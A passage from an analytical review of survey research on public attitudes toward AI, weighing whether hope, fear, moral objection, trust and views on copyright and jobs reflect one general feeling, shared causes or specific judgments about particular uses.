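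Even so, the results suggest a problem with the scales. In the AI Attitudes Inventory, several positive statements are about what AI could do for the respondent, such as helping with their professional development. Most of the negative ones are about society or misuse by other people, including cyberattacks and the manipulation of public opinion. Someone who likes using a chatbot and fears what AI will do to elections would score high on both halves, but may be judging two different things rather than having mixed feelings about one.

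### What ambivalence does to the idea of a single feeling

Ambivalence about AI, meaning high hope together with high fear, is easy to find in answers to individual statements. Of Schepman and Rodway's 99 participants, 86 agreed that AI has many beneficial applications and 75 agreed that it threatens job security, so at least 62 agreed with both. Only 14 reported an instinctive dislike of AI, so most who saw a threat to jobs didn't report the dislike that is supposed to produce such worries.

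Fewer people count as ambivalent if that means being above average in both hope and fear. If scores follow a bell curve, the Inventory's correlation implies that about 20% of people are, and ATTARI-12's implies about 13%. The figure would be 25% if hope and fear were unrelated, and zero if they were perfect opposites. Some of the people above average in both probably tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content.

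Just as many people would be below average on both hope and fear. A single score from dislike to liking puts these people, who have hardly any views, in the middle with the ambivalent, who have strong ones. The middle answer in a poll has the same problem. Some of the Americans who told Gallup that AI does as much harm as good may have meant a lot of both, and others not much of either.

If hope and fear were opposite ends of one feeling, anything linked to more hope should be linked to less fear to about the same degree. Rózsa, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, tested a Hungarian translation of the scale on 704 people, mostly women and drawn from university communities. Among the 260 with data on AI use, people who used AI more often were considerably more hopeful (a correlation of 0.48) but only slightly less fearful (-0.14).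 A tendency to agree with survey statements is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because how often someone uses AI is a factual question. The result suggests that people can find AI useful without losing much of their fear, though it doesn't show that using AI creates hope, since hopeful people may choose to use it more.

In Krägeloh's study, adults who reported more depression, anxiety and stress scored slightly higher on both hope and fear (correlations of 0.12 to 0.29). Krägeloh suggests that distressed people may be more alert to both AI's benefits and its risks. But the same pattern would appear if some people gave high ratings on every question.

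Ambivalence could also explain why, in Pew's 2024 data, people's worries about six harms were only loosely linked to whether they felt more excited or more concerned about AI overall. Someone can be very worried about all six and still be excited. The worries may therefore share something closer to fear than to a general dislike of AI. That weakens the strictest form of the general-feeling account, in which one feeling sets a person's view of both AI's benefits and its dangers. A looser form, in which fear of one danger spreads to other dangers and hope for one benefit spreads to other benefits, fits these results better.

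## Where does the general feeling come from?

Some people are far more worried about AI than others, across many issues at once. Researchers have considered moral conviction, general attitudes to technology, and distrust of whoever controls AI as possible sources of this difference. The general-feeling account is correct for people who have come to see AI itself as wrong. The shared-cause account fits better for people who are wary of AI because they are wary of science or big companies, since their feeling has little to do with AI in particular.

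### Moral conviction

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint by the psychologists Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues, tests whether Americans have moralized AI, meaning they have come to see it as wrong in itself. The versions posted in 2025 included two studies, and the preprint has since expanded to four.

In an analysis of 69,890 US news headlines from 2018 to 2024, the level of moral language about AI was comparable to that about genetically modified food and vaccines, though AI ranked above both. Moral language about AI surged after the launches of the image generator DALL-E and of ChatGPT, most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. That was little time to gather evidence about the product's effects, so the rise looks more like a quick reaction than a considered one. But headlines show what journalists write about, and a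 headline with moral language may report a specific complaint, such as an artist accusing a company of theft.

The researchers then asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. They looked for three signs of moral conviction:

- Consequence insensitivity means saying one would still oppose a thing even if it proved safe and beneficial.
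- Quantity insensitivity means seeing a little of it as just as wrong as a lot.
- Universalism means seeing it as wrong everywhere, whatever the local customs.

Most opponents showed all three signs, though chatbots seem to have been an exception to the first, disregard for risks and benefits. In an early version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most opponents of AI art, AI companions and legal AI showed this disregard, but the researchers did not find the same for chatbots.

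Opponents were a minority, ranging from 6% to 44% of participants depending on the use of AI. If just over half of them held moral objections, moral opponents would make up about 3% of the public for the least opposed use and 22% for the most opposed. Since about half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, much of that concern must come from something other than moral objections. In his introduction to a follow-up essay, *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (Oldemburgo de Mello, 2026), Inzlicht also describes the people who moralize AI as a minority "despite how loud they are".

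The most direct evidence for a general feeling comes from structural equation modeling, a relative of factor analysis that compares how well different sets of hidden variables reproduce people's answers. A single hidden variable captured moralization best. People who morally objected to one use of AI tended to morally object to others as well, and the researchers conclude that AI provokes a general moral sentiment.

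That doesn't mean the same people opposed everything. If the samples were similar, at most 6 of every 44 people who opposed the least popular use could also have opposed the most popular one. A single factor can still fit these answers if some people feel more moral unease than others and some uses of AI take more unease to provoke opposition. Mildly uneasy people would oppose only the least popular uses, and very uneasy people would oppose nearly every use. The factor would explain why some people oppose more uses than others, but not why one use provokes seven times as much opposition as another.

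In the final study, the researchers invited earlier participants back, one group after 75 days and the other after 573, and gave them a grading task in which they benefited from using AI. Each additional standard deviation of moralization (roughly the typical distance from the average score) was associated with 42% less use of AI. If that drop compounds, someone one standard deviation above average would use AI about a third as much as someone one standard deviation below (0.58 × 0.58 = 0.34).

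This is the preprint's strongest evidence, because people gave up a benefit to avoid AI. Their earlier answers also couldn't have been excuses for that choice, since they hadn't faced it yet. But they may have had reasons besides moral conviction. People who think AI makes too many mistakes, or who have never learned to use it, may also score high on moralization but avoid AI for those practical reasons. Others may object to AI grading in particular, because they think it's unfair for a machine to judge people's work.

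### Are opponents' practical reasons rationalizations?

People with moral objections typically defended them in practical terms. In the early version, the researchers took the single factor as support for the idea that moral attitudes come first and shape "later rationalizations" about AI's effects. Suppose a man complains that AI uses too much water and, when told the figures are exaggerated, complains that chatbots make things up. If this idea is right, he would find another complaint if chatbots stopped making things up, because neither of the first two was his real reason.

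If that were generally true, it would be strong evidence for the general-feeling account, and making AI safer would do little to win over its opponents. The latest version concludes only that resistance to AI is partly moral.

A single factor can't show that the moral attitude came first. The same pattern would appear if people had learned of several real harms, concluded from them that AI was wrong, and then applied that conclusion to new uses. The final study establishes an order in time only between moral attitudes and later use of AI. To show that moral attitudes come before practical beliefs, researchers would have to measure both more than once and see which changed first.

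Changing the subject after losing an argument is also weak evidence of rationalization, because a person can have several sound objections. A lawyer might refuse to use AI because it invents court cases, because her clients' secrets could leak, and because nobody is liable for its mistakes. Any one of these reasons is enough for her. If a new model stops inventing cases, she should still refuse for the other two reasons, but an observer couldn't tell her apart from the man with the water complaint.

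Asking people whether they would still oppose AI if it were safe and beneficial tests for consequence insensitivity and sets aside all the practical objections at once. The man should say yes and the lawyer no. But people may not accept the hypothetical premise. A father who thinks AI companions are bad for lonely teenagers may be unable to imagine a safe one, and answer about the products he knows. It is also easy to say that nothing would change your mind, and people may be more flexible when they see real evidence.

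Research on military AI has a related problem. Jungherr and colleagues measured principled opposition to autonomous weapons with three statements, including one that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. They note that these statements are less suited to detecting opposition that depends on results. A survey would have to vary the expected performance, legality, harm to civilians or strategic consequences to detect that. The same approach would improve the test of rationalization. Researchers could ask opponents to list all their reasons in advance, show them real evidence against each one, and see how many still objected.

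Even a sincere refusal to weigh consequences can come from a specific objection rather than a general feeling about AI. Some objections are about how a thing is made or what it replaces, so its benefits don't remove them. An illustrator who thinks image generators rest on stolen drawings would object however good the pictures were. Her objection is moral, but it is about one specific harm. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) similarly notes that people welcome AI tools that help artists come up with ideas but fiercely criticize systems that copy an artist's style without permission. Someone who opposes "AI art" in a survey may be thinking only of the systems that copy.

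The claim that moral opposition is general therefore rests on the single factor, which covers uses of AI but not issues like copyright, jobs, safety and machine consciousness. A person could object to AI companions and AI art without having any view on extinction. Many people also think of art, legal advice and romance as work or relationships for human beings, so the factor might partly reflect a belief that machines shouldn't take over such roles. A survey could test this by including uses that people don't think of as human roles, such as filtering spam or predicting when a pump will fail.

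Practical considerations matter to people in general. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* describes a meta-analysis of 163 studies, with more than 80,000 participants, which found that people prefer AI only when they see it as more capable than a human and the task doesn't call for personalization. If opinions just followed a gut feeling, perceived capability would make little difference. But people also resisted AI that outperformed humans when the task felt personal, as medical decisions often do. That resistance could be a moral objection or a practical judgment that a machine will miss what is particular about a patient. A minority might also reject AI however well it performed, and the averages wouldn't show it.

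The preprint's lead author, Oldemburgo de Mello, has since asked whether moral opposition to AI is justified, given what is known about AI and moralization. According to Inzlicht's introduction, Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that a principled refusal could be reasonable. Showing that an objection is moral doesn't show that it is mistaken, or that the practical reasons people give alongside it are insincere. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that a minority of Americans morally object to several uses of AI, and that people with stronger objections use AI less.

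### Outlook on technology

People's views of AI may also reflect how they feel about science and technology in general. Researchers can test this with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, family and politics. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analyzed provisional data from the survey's latest wave, covering 40,960 respondents in 24 country samples, including the United States.

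One question was whether AI was good or bad for humanity. Of the 33,803 people who chose one or the other, 57% said it was good. Most of those who chose neither said they had never heard of AI.

Flanders and Nungsari trained a machine-learning model to predict this answer from 287 other pieces of information about each person. The best predictor was whether the person thought science and technology made the world better or worse. They also trained ten models for each country, each using a different random split of the data. In 20 of the 24 countries, the science question was among the ten best predictors in at least half of the models. No other question did this in more than five countries.

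The science question is the best predictor, but it isn't a very powerful one. Given one person who thinks AI is good and one who thinks it is bad, the full model ranks them correctly about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the science question, the model does so about 75% of the time. The drop may be small partly because other answers, such as those about education and trust in experts, contain some of the same information.

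The link also varied between countries. Flanders and Nungsari sorted them into three groups by their people's values and social position. In a mostly secular and socially liberal group that includes the United States, Sweden and Japan, people who were one standard deviation more optimistic about science than their compatriots were about 14 percentage points more likely to view AI favorably. In a mixed group that includes Kenya, Peru and Pakistan, the difference was 8 points. In the third group, made up of Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, the difference was absent or slightly reversed, though the estimate was imprecise. That group was the least optimistic about science but had the largest share of people who viewed AI favorably, at 66%, which suggests that people can come to like AI without being enthusiastic about science.

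In a stronger version of the shared-cause account, opinions on AI would follow from a person's whole outlook on life. Flanders and Nungsari tested this by sorting respondents into eleven profiles based on their values and social position. They left out opinions on AI so that the profiles wouldn't match those opinions by design. The table shows five of the eleven, including the most and least favorable to AI.

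| Profile | Share who think AI is good for humanity |
|---|---|
| Secular, liberal about private life, less trusting of institutions | 62.2% |
| Religious, strict about personal morality, poorer, in favor of redistribution | 60.3% |
| Very secular, socially liberal, open to outsiders | 54.1% |
| Hostile to immigrants and other outsiders | 51.1% |
| Religious and traditional about family, but not authoritarian | 49.1% |

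People's values barely predicted whether they thought AI was good or bad. The eleven value profiles together accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in answers. Without knowing anyone's profile, the best guess would always be "good", which would be right about 57% of the time. Knowing the profiles would change the guess only for people in the least favorable one, and would raise the success rate by less than 0.2 percentage points.

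Who belonged to each profile depended on choices in the analysis, but the link remained weak regardless. When Flanders and Nungsari rebuilt the profiles in two other ways, with equal numbers from each country, the profiles still explained no more than about 1% of the variation. Their plausible explanation is that political parties and social groups haven't yet given people a standard position on AI. If that changes, opinion on AI could become much more closely tied to wider values.

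The World Values Survey is evidence against the idea that opinions about AI are simply part of a worldview, but it gives some support to the narrower idea that they partly express faith in science. That support is uncertain because AI is a technology. Someone who dislikes AI may have been thinking of it when they said that technology makes the world worse, and then their feeling about AI shaped their answer about technology. Flanders and Nungsari treat the two questions as related but distinct, and a survey that asks both at the same time can't show which attitude came first.

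### Distrust of companies and governments

People can choose whether to buy a laptop, but they have less choice about AI. Schepman and Rodway (2022) point out in *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)* that large companies and governments make many of the decisions to introduce it. Most people can't assess the risks of AI themselves or do much to control them, so they have to rely on the organizations that can. Anyone who distrusts those organizations has a reason to be wary of AI, whatever the technology is like.

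Schepman and Rodway tested whether distrust of corporations and general trust predicted scores on their scale, which measures positive and negative attitudes to AI separately. The analysis also included demographics and personality. People who distrusted corporations more were more negative about AI overall, and people who were more trusting in general saw more benefits in AI. Schepman and Rodway suggest that these links may reflect whom people credit for AI's benefits and whom they blame for its drawbacks.

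The link with corporate distrust is some of the best evidence for the shared-cause account. In the British research on genetically modified food, people's attitudes to the food seemed to affect their trust in regulation more than the reverse. Attitudes to AI are less likely to have caused the corporate distrust, because people distrusted corporations in general and not just those responsible for one technology. Schepman and Rodway also published their results in June 2022, before ChatGPT, when fewer people would have had feelings about AI strong enough to affect their view of business as a whole.

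However, some of the link may be built into the scale. Its negative half includes concern about unethical uses of AI, and someone who thinks corporations behave unethically would expect them to use AI unethically too. That person would score as more negative about AI even if they had no feeling about the technology itself. This is how distrust should work under the shared-cause account, but it also means the scale can't fully separate attitudes to AI from attitudes to the organizations that use it.

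The World Values Survey suggests that trust in government relates to views of AI differently from trust in business. In the model's predictions, confidence in business and trust in other people were associated with a favorable view of AI. But people with more confidence in government than others in their country could view AI less favorably, after the model accounted for their other characteristics. The result was different for a broader measure of whether institutions are competent and honest, which also covered corruption and unfair elections. People who rated their institutions well on this measure viewed AI more favorably in two of the three groups of countries, including the one with the United States.

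Flanders and Nungsari describe two ways trust could affect attitudes to AI. People who trust institutions may expect them to govern AI responsibly. Others may welcome AI because they distrust the people it would replace. For instance, someone who has had to bribe an official for a permit might prefer a machine to make the decision. The survey had no question about whether people wanted AI to replace any particular institution, so it can't show how common either reaction is. But if both occur, asking people how much they trust "those in charge" will lead researchers to underestimate how much trust matters, because the two effects partly cancel out.

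Distrust of companies should also affect some AI issues more than others. It gives people a reason to worry about company decisions, such as layoffs, but much less reason to think that a machine could suffer. The studies by Schepman and Rodway and by Flanders and Nungsari measured overall attitudes, so they can't show whether distrust works this way.

### How much could a shared cause explain?

To explain why AI worries correlate, a wider attitude must be strongly linked to each of them. As with a factor in factor analysis, an attitude that correlates at 0.3 with each of two worries would produce a correlation of only 0.09 (0.3 × 0.3) between them.

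The last column of the table shows how strongly two worries would still correlate among people with the same attitude, assuming a total correlation of 0.48, the Clearer Thinking average. If the shared-cause account is right, this remaining correlation should be low.

| Correlation of the attitude with each worry | Correlation it produces between two worries | Correlation left among people who share the attitude |
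|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 0.69 | 0.48 | 0 |

Optimism about science probably falls around the second or third row. In the group of countries that includes the United States, the 14-point difference in favorable views of AI equals a correlation of about 0.3. It would be closer to 0.4 if people could have given graded answers instead of choosing between good and bad. If optimism about science were linked as closely to each separate worry, it could account for a fifth to a third of the Clearer Thinking correlation.

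This rough estimate could be too high or too low. The 14-point figure is adjusted for ten other measures, such as education and trust in institutions, so the full link may be stronger. But the estimate uses a person's overall view of AI in place of their separate worries, and the two were only loosely connected in Pew's 2024 data.

Several shared causes could together produce a larger correlation. If distrust of companies also correlated at 0.4 with each worry, and were uncorrelated with optimism about science, the two together would produce a correlation of 0.32 between any two worries. That is two-thirds of the Clearer Thinking average, and a larger share of what might remain after removing acquiescence. If people who doubt science also tend to distrust companies, the combined effect would be smaller, because the two attitudes would partly overlap.

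A survey could measure the combined effect directly by asking the same people about their separate AI worries, their trust in science and their distrust of companies.

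## Do people tell one use of AI from another?

People rate some uses of AI far more favorably than others, and they object to different uses for different reasons. This is the strongest evidence for the specific-harm account, though it doesn't refute the general-feeling account on its own.

### Seventy-one scenarios

The German study by Brauner and colleagues provides the widest range of evidence, using 71 statements about AI's future. Participants matched the population on characteristics such as age, gender and education. Each participant rated 15 of the statements on six-point scales for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and overall value, from negative to positive. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from -100 to 100. The average statement scored -19.7 on overall value, and only 16 of the 71 scored above zero.

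The most welcome scenarios were that AI improves our health (23.8), serves as a conversation partner in elderly care (18.1) and helps me with my tasks (17.6). The least welcome were that criminals misuse AI (-66.1) and that AI decides about our death (-51.4), supervises our private life (-50.6) and determines warfare (-50.6).

Some of this range comes from the statements themselves, since people dislike crime whatever they think of AI. Comparing scenarios from the same area of life is a better test.

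| More welcome | Value | Less welcome | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out medical diagnoses | 16.0 | Decides on medical treatments | -15.1 |
| Prevents crimes | 11.5 | Administers justice in legal matters | -43.3 |
| Is a conversation partner in elderly care | 18.1 | Is a family member | -32.3 |
| Supervises our behavior in public | -21.9 | Supervises our private life | -50.6 |

About 230 people rated each scenario, so a gap of around 10 points could be due to chance, but these gaps range from 29 to 55 points. In each pair, the less welcome scenario gives AI more authority or a more intimate role in people's lives.

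A similar distinction may explain an apparent conflict between US polls. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (September 2025) reported that Americans are open to AI in medicine. But Quinnipiac University (2025) reported that they were wary of AI influencing personal outcomes, including healthcare, and more open to it in policing. In a later poll, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked who should read medical scans if AI proved more accurate than a human. 3% would rely on AI alone, 14% on a human alone, and 81% wanted both. Many people seem to welcome AI in medicine as long as it doesn't decide alone.

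Brauner and colleagues could predict a scenario's overall value very accurately from its average risk and benefit ratings:

value = 1.2 - (0.49 × risk) + (0.67 × benefit)

This formula leaves out a small term that was not statistically significant. For the scenario in which AI destroys many jobs, risk was 48.7 and benefit was -13.6, so the formula gives a value of about -32, close to the actual -33.5. The full model explained 96.5% of the variation among the 71 averages. A scenario's value had almost no correlation (0.05) with how likely people thought it was.

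People's ratings of risk and benefit were also partly separate. They rated AI that creates valuable art as the second-safest scenario but the second least useful. If they were rating it only on dislike, we would expect them to have called it dangerous as well as useless.

*Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), a companion study, compared 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts on the same scenarios. The experts thought the scenarios were more likely, less risky and more useful, and viewed them more favorably. In forming an overall view, the public gave risk half as much weight as benefit, while the experts gave it a third as much. The public's figure depends on the analysis, and is nearly three-quarters under the formula above. Experts know more about AI, but they also chose to work on it, so their lower risk ratings could reflect knowledge,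 a liking for AI, or both.

### Different uses, different objections

If all opposition to AI came from one feeling, people should give much the same reasons for objecting to different unpopular uses. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked people for their judgments and the reasons behind them. Another version of the study is titled *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* The researchers preregistered the study, recording their predictions and planned analysis before collecting data.

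The 589 participants matched the US population on sex, age and political affiliation. The researchers drew up 100 applications, covering subjects such as romance, child care, hiring, courts and weapons. One-fifth concerned how people treat AI systems. Each participant saw 12 applications and ticked whichever of five qualities applied: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, and reducing accountability. They then rated how acceptable each application was, from 1 to 7. Average ratings ranged from 1.31 for letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant.

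The table shows three unpopular applications and the share of participants who ticked each quality.

| | Letting AI decide on nuclear launches | Romance with an AI robot | Justifying a personal decision by citing AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability (1 to 7) | 1.31 | 1.89 | 2.08 |
| Risky | 94% | 42% | 34% |
| Beneficial to someone | 8% | 11% | 5% |
| Dishonest | 38% | 26% | 45% |
| Unnatural | 62% | 97% | 67% |
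| Reduces accountability | 64% | 12% | 81% |

People rejected all three applications but gave different reasons. They objected to nuclear weapons mainly because they seemed dangerous, to the robot because it seemed unnatural, and to ending a relationship on an AI's recommendation because it seemed to dodge responsibility. Across all 100 applications, the five qualities were only loosely related, with an average correlation of 0.26 (ignoring whether each was positive or negative). Riskier applications were hardly any more likely to seem dishonest (a correlation of 0.04).

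Eriksson and colleagues had predicted that the five qualities would explain at least half of the variation in average acceptability. The qualities explained 91.4%, even though the researchers estimated each application's score using a formula based only on the other 99. Risk and benefit alone explained 69.6%, so people's moral judgments of AI involve more than weighing danger against usefulness.

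The weight of each quality also depended on the setting. For personal uses, benefit mattered most. If the other four qualities were equal, an application that everyone saw as beneficial would score about 2.7 points higher than one that nobody saw as beneficial. For uses by organizations, unnaturalness and dishonesty mattered most. Reduced accountability lowered the acceptability of organizational uses by up to one point, but made almost no difference for personal uses. People may think an employer or a court owes others an explanation more than someone managing their own affairs does.

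### Correlations across scenarios and across people

These results describe averages for each use of AI, whereas the general-feeling account is mainly about differences between people. The same ratings can give completely different correlations across scenarios and across people. Suppose three people rate the risk and benefit of three uses of AI from 0 to 10. Each cell shows risk first, then benefit.

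| | Spam filters | Medical scans | Driverless cars | Person's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 2, 4 | 4, 6 | 6, 8 | 4, 6 |
| Eli | 3, 3 | 5, 5 | 7, 7 | 5, 5 |
| Fay | 4, 2 | 6, 4 | 8, 6 | 6, 4 |
| Average for the use | 3, 3 | 5, 5 | 7, 7 | 5, 5 |

In the bottom row, the uses rated riskier are also rated more beneficial, so the correlation across uses is 1. In the last column, the people who see more risk see less benefit, so the correlation across people is -1. Both correlations are correct, because all three people agree that driverless cars are riskier and more useful than spam filters, while Fay has a more negative view of every use than Dana does.

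In the German data, the public generally saw less benefit in the scenarios it considered riskier. The correlation between average risk and average benefit across the 71 scenarios was -0.52. People who saw more risk in AI also generally saw less benefit in it, with a correlation of -0.64 across the 1,100 participants. This second correlation is close to the -0.59 that Schepman and Rodway found between hope and fear. It fits the general-feeling account, although a shared cause such as faith in science could also produce it.

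CBS News (2026) found a similar link in a March poll of 2,500 US adults. Those who wouldn't want AI to handle their finances or drive their taxi were also more likely to say the military shouldn't use it to analyze intelligence. They could still see a large difference between using AI to drive a taxi and using it to analyze military intelligence.

Correlations across scenarios also tend to look stronger than those across people, because averaging many ratings cancels out individual differences. In the US study, people found applications more acceptable when they had more experience with them, with a correlation of about 0.7 across applications. But for a typical personal application, the correlation between experience and acceptance across individuals was only 0.34.

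For the same reason, explaining 91% or 96% of the differences between averages can still leave most of the variation in individual judgments unexplained. Eriksson and colleagues calculated that differences between applications made up 36.7% of the variance in individual judgments. For the value ratings in the German study, the published averages and overall spread imply a share of only about 13%. The rest combines each person's general outlook on AI, their particular views of each use, and noise. A general feeling could therefore still matter a great deal, even if we could explain almost perfectly which uses the public prefers.

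### Can a risk rating express a feeling?

The specific-harm account holds only if people's risk ratings reflect what they think a use of AI would do. But people may call a use risky because they find it repellent, an example of the affect heuristic. Risk ratings would then predict ratings of overall value because both reflected the same reaction.

Participants in the German survey answered quickly. The median participant finished in 9.8 minutes, including 75 scenario ratings, which is less than eight seconds per rating. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures quick judgments rather than thorough assessments. They also asked about the risk to society, but left those answers out of the analysis because they correlated so strongly with answers about personal risk (0.93).

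Some scenarios that describe good outcomes also received poor ratings. Participants rated AI that helps us have better relationships at -31.6 for value, 32.5 for risk and -33.8 for benefit. They rated AI that creates many jobs and AI that increases social justice as slightly negative and fairly risky. More jobs are hardly a danger in themselves, so people were probably reacting to AI's involvement. Some may have had a specific worry, such as becoming dependent on AI. Others may have doubted that AI would have these effects, since participants thought all three scenarios unlikely.

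Eriksson and colleagues tested whether people's reasons merely restated their verdicts. For each application, they compared the qualities ticked by people who found it acceptable with those ticked by people who found it unacceptable. The two sides largely agreed on which applications were riskier (a correlation of 0.69) and which reduced accountability more (0.66). If risk ratings only expressed opposition, supporters and opponents would have no reason to agree so closely.

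They agreed much less about which applications were beneficial (0.20). Perceived benefit best predicted overall value in Germany and the acceptability of personal uses in the United States, so the best predictor may also be the one that depends most on people's existing attitudes.

In a stricter test, the researchers gave equal weight to the views of each application's supporters and opponents, so that an application wouldn't seem riskier just because it had more opponents. The five qualities then explained 46.6% of the variation in acceptability, about half of the original figure. Feeling may account for some of the drop, but so may small numbers, since only about 70 people rated each application. Letting AI decide on nuclear launches had an average acceptability rating of 1.31, so no more than about five people could have found it acceptable, and their answers counted as much as everyone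 else's combined.

Even the stricter test can't rule out a feeling that both sides share. Supporters and opponents of robot romance might both tick "unnatural" because they find it a little creepy. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that unnaturalness captures an intuitive reaction that reasoning doesn't fully explain. But that feeling would be about robot romance, so it wouldn't make AI fraud detection seem unnatural.

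### Hope for science, worry about jobs

Ordinary polls show similar distinctions. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll report, Americans were optimistic about scientific advances in AI but concerned that AI may take jobs. Most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Pessimism outweighed optimism overall, but people wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

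People also distinguish between dangers. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey asked the same people about science and the economy, so it can also show whether individuals view the two differently. Only 19% expected AI to have a positive impact on the US economy, compared with 57% for medical research. Even if everyone who was positive about the economy was also positive about research, at least 38% of adults were positive about research but not about the economy. Those adults couldn't have been applying a single feeling equally to every issue.

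Many people also hold mixed views of the companies that make AI. In May, CBS News (2026) asked US adults what AI companies were trying to encourage. Most said replacing human workers (78%) and making scientific and medical advances (71%), so at least 49% must have said both.

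## Do views on copyright and jobs depend on what people stand to lose?

Most people who object to AI companies training on copyrighted work have little at risk themselves, so personal stakes can't explain most public opinion on copyright. The role of personal stakes is harder to judge for jobs. Many more people have something to lose, but people who use AI every day at work tend to worry less about job losses than people who don't use it.

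### Testing for a personal stake

If attitudes to AI follow specific harms, artists should be more worried than other people about copyright, and workers whose tasks AI can do should be more worried about jobs. If attitudes follow a general feeling, knowing what people stand to lose should help little in predicting their views on these issues once their overall attitude to AI is known.

Comparing people with and without a stake after adjusting for their general attitude to AI can hide part of the stake's effect. If an illustrator loses commissions and turns against AI as a whole, the adjustment removes that change. It therefore helps to also compare the groups on an issue where the illustrator has nothing to lose. Suppose artists score 3 points higher than other people on worry about copyright and 1 point higher on worry about machine consciousness. Then 1 point of the copyright gap could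 reflect a more negative feeling about AI in general, and the other 2 would be specific to copyright.

How much a stake explains also depends on how many people have one. If opinions vary equally among people with and without a stake, then:

share of variance explained = p(1 - p)d² / (1 + p(1 - p)d²)

Here p is the proportion of people with a stake, and d is the gap between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations.

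| People with a stake | Gap of half a standard deviation | Gap of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 25% | 4% | 16% |
| 50% | 6% | 20% |

If 2% of adults were artists, and they worried far more about copyright than everyone else, being an artist would still explain only about 2% of the variation in the public's worry. An equally large gap in worry between workers with exposed jobs and those with secure jobs could explain ten times as much.

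### Polls on credit and consent

In February 2024, Pew Research Center (2024) asked 10,133 US adults whether AI programs that generate text and images need to credit their sources. Of these, 54% said yes, 14% said no and about a third weren't sure.

| What the AI program produces | Should credit its sources |
|---|---|
| Text that nearly matches a journalist's, word for word | 75% |
| An image in the style of a current artist | 67% |
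| Text in the style of a current author | 67% |
| Text in the style of a famous author who died many years ago | 65% |
| Information that many news organizations reported | 61% |
| A movie script in the style of a popular movie | About 60% |
| A summary of information about the US population | 60% |

Support for giving credit was 15 points higher for near-copying than for a summary of population facts, so the details made some difference. But it hardly mattered whether the author was alive to lose anything, and most people wanted credit even for facts that nobody owns. Many seem to have applied a broad rule that writers should name their sources, which they may have learned at school. Pew didn't ask whether human writers should follow the same rule, so the poll can't show how much of the demand for credit is about AI.

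Some people also seem to form an opinion only when given a concrete case. The share who weren't sure fell from about a third on the general question to 19% on the question about the journalist's text.

Consent is a separate matter from credit. In May 2024, the polling firm YouGov asked 12,876 US adults whether companies should be allowed to train AI on the open internet, including large amounts of copyrighted data. Of these, 44% said no, 20% said yes and 36% gave neither answer. Democrats (43%) and Republicans (48%) were about equally opposed. Opinion in Britain also looks unsettled, as none of the five answers won a majority in YouGov's *Under what circumstances should AI companies be allowed to ‘scrape’ content* (2026), a March poll of 9,816 adults.

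The 44% of Americans who opposed training must include many people who don't make a living from creative work. Some may still have felt they had a small stake, because anyone who has posted photos or reviews online may have supplied training data.

### Expecting harm to artists but supporting AI art

Many people who expect AI to hurt artists support AI art anyway. For *Artists or art thieves?* (2024), Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues surveyed 1,035 US adults in December 2022, using quotas to match the population. More respondents supported developing AI art generators (36%) than opposed it (20%), although 51% expected the generators to take jobs from human artists and 47% expected them to steal artists' styles.

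People who expected one of these harms tended to expect the other (a correlation of 0.60), but expecting them was almost uncorrelated with support for AI art (-0.05). This near-zero correlation counts against the general-feeling account, because people who dislike AI should both oppose AI art and expect it to do harm. It also counts against the simplest specific-harm account, in which people who expect more harm should be less supportive.

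One possible explanation is that most respondents weren't artists, so they could believe that artists would suffer without holding it against a tool they might enjoy using. If so, views would depend on what people stand to lose, but Brewer and colleagues didn't compare artists with other people. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, could also hide a negative correlation, because four of the five questions asked people whether they agreed with a statement.

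The survey included an experiment in which participants saw either no tweet or one of four real tweets, chosen at random, before answering. The table shows how each tweet changed average answers on scales from 0 to 4, compared with no tweet. Only the two changes in bold were statistically significant.

| Tweet | Support for AI art | Belief that it takes jobs and steals styles |
|---|---|---|
| An AI company founder calls AI art "real art" | **+0.23** | -0.14 |
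| An artist is "extremely concerned" that AI art looks human-made | **-0.28** | +0.18 |
| CNN reports that artists are furious that their work trained AI | -0.16 | +0.01 |
| The New York Times gives both sides of a dispute over an AI picture that won a prize | -0.08 | +0.01 |

The CNN tweet was the only one about training data, and it had no clear effect on either measure. The tweet from the concerned artist, who was worried about how closely AI art resembled human art, had more effect on support. So people weren't responding especially strongly to the copyright complaint. But the tweets also had different pictures and sources, either of which could have affected the results.

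People who saw the founder's tweet were 0.51 points more supportive than those who saw the concerned artist's, and their belief in harm to artists was 0.32 points lower. The affect heuristic predicts that support and belief in harm will move in opposite directions. But this result isn't strong evidence for a general feeling, because a tweet about what AI art can do is relevant to both.

### What artists want

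Artists seem more worried about AI art than the public is, but as a group they don't reject it. Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues (2024) surveyed 459 people who identified as artists or worked in the arts for *Foregrounding Artist Opinions*. Between March and September 2023, they recruited about half through social media, flyers and personal contacts, and the rest from an online panel.

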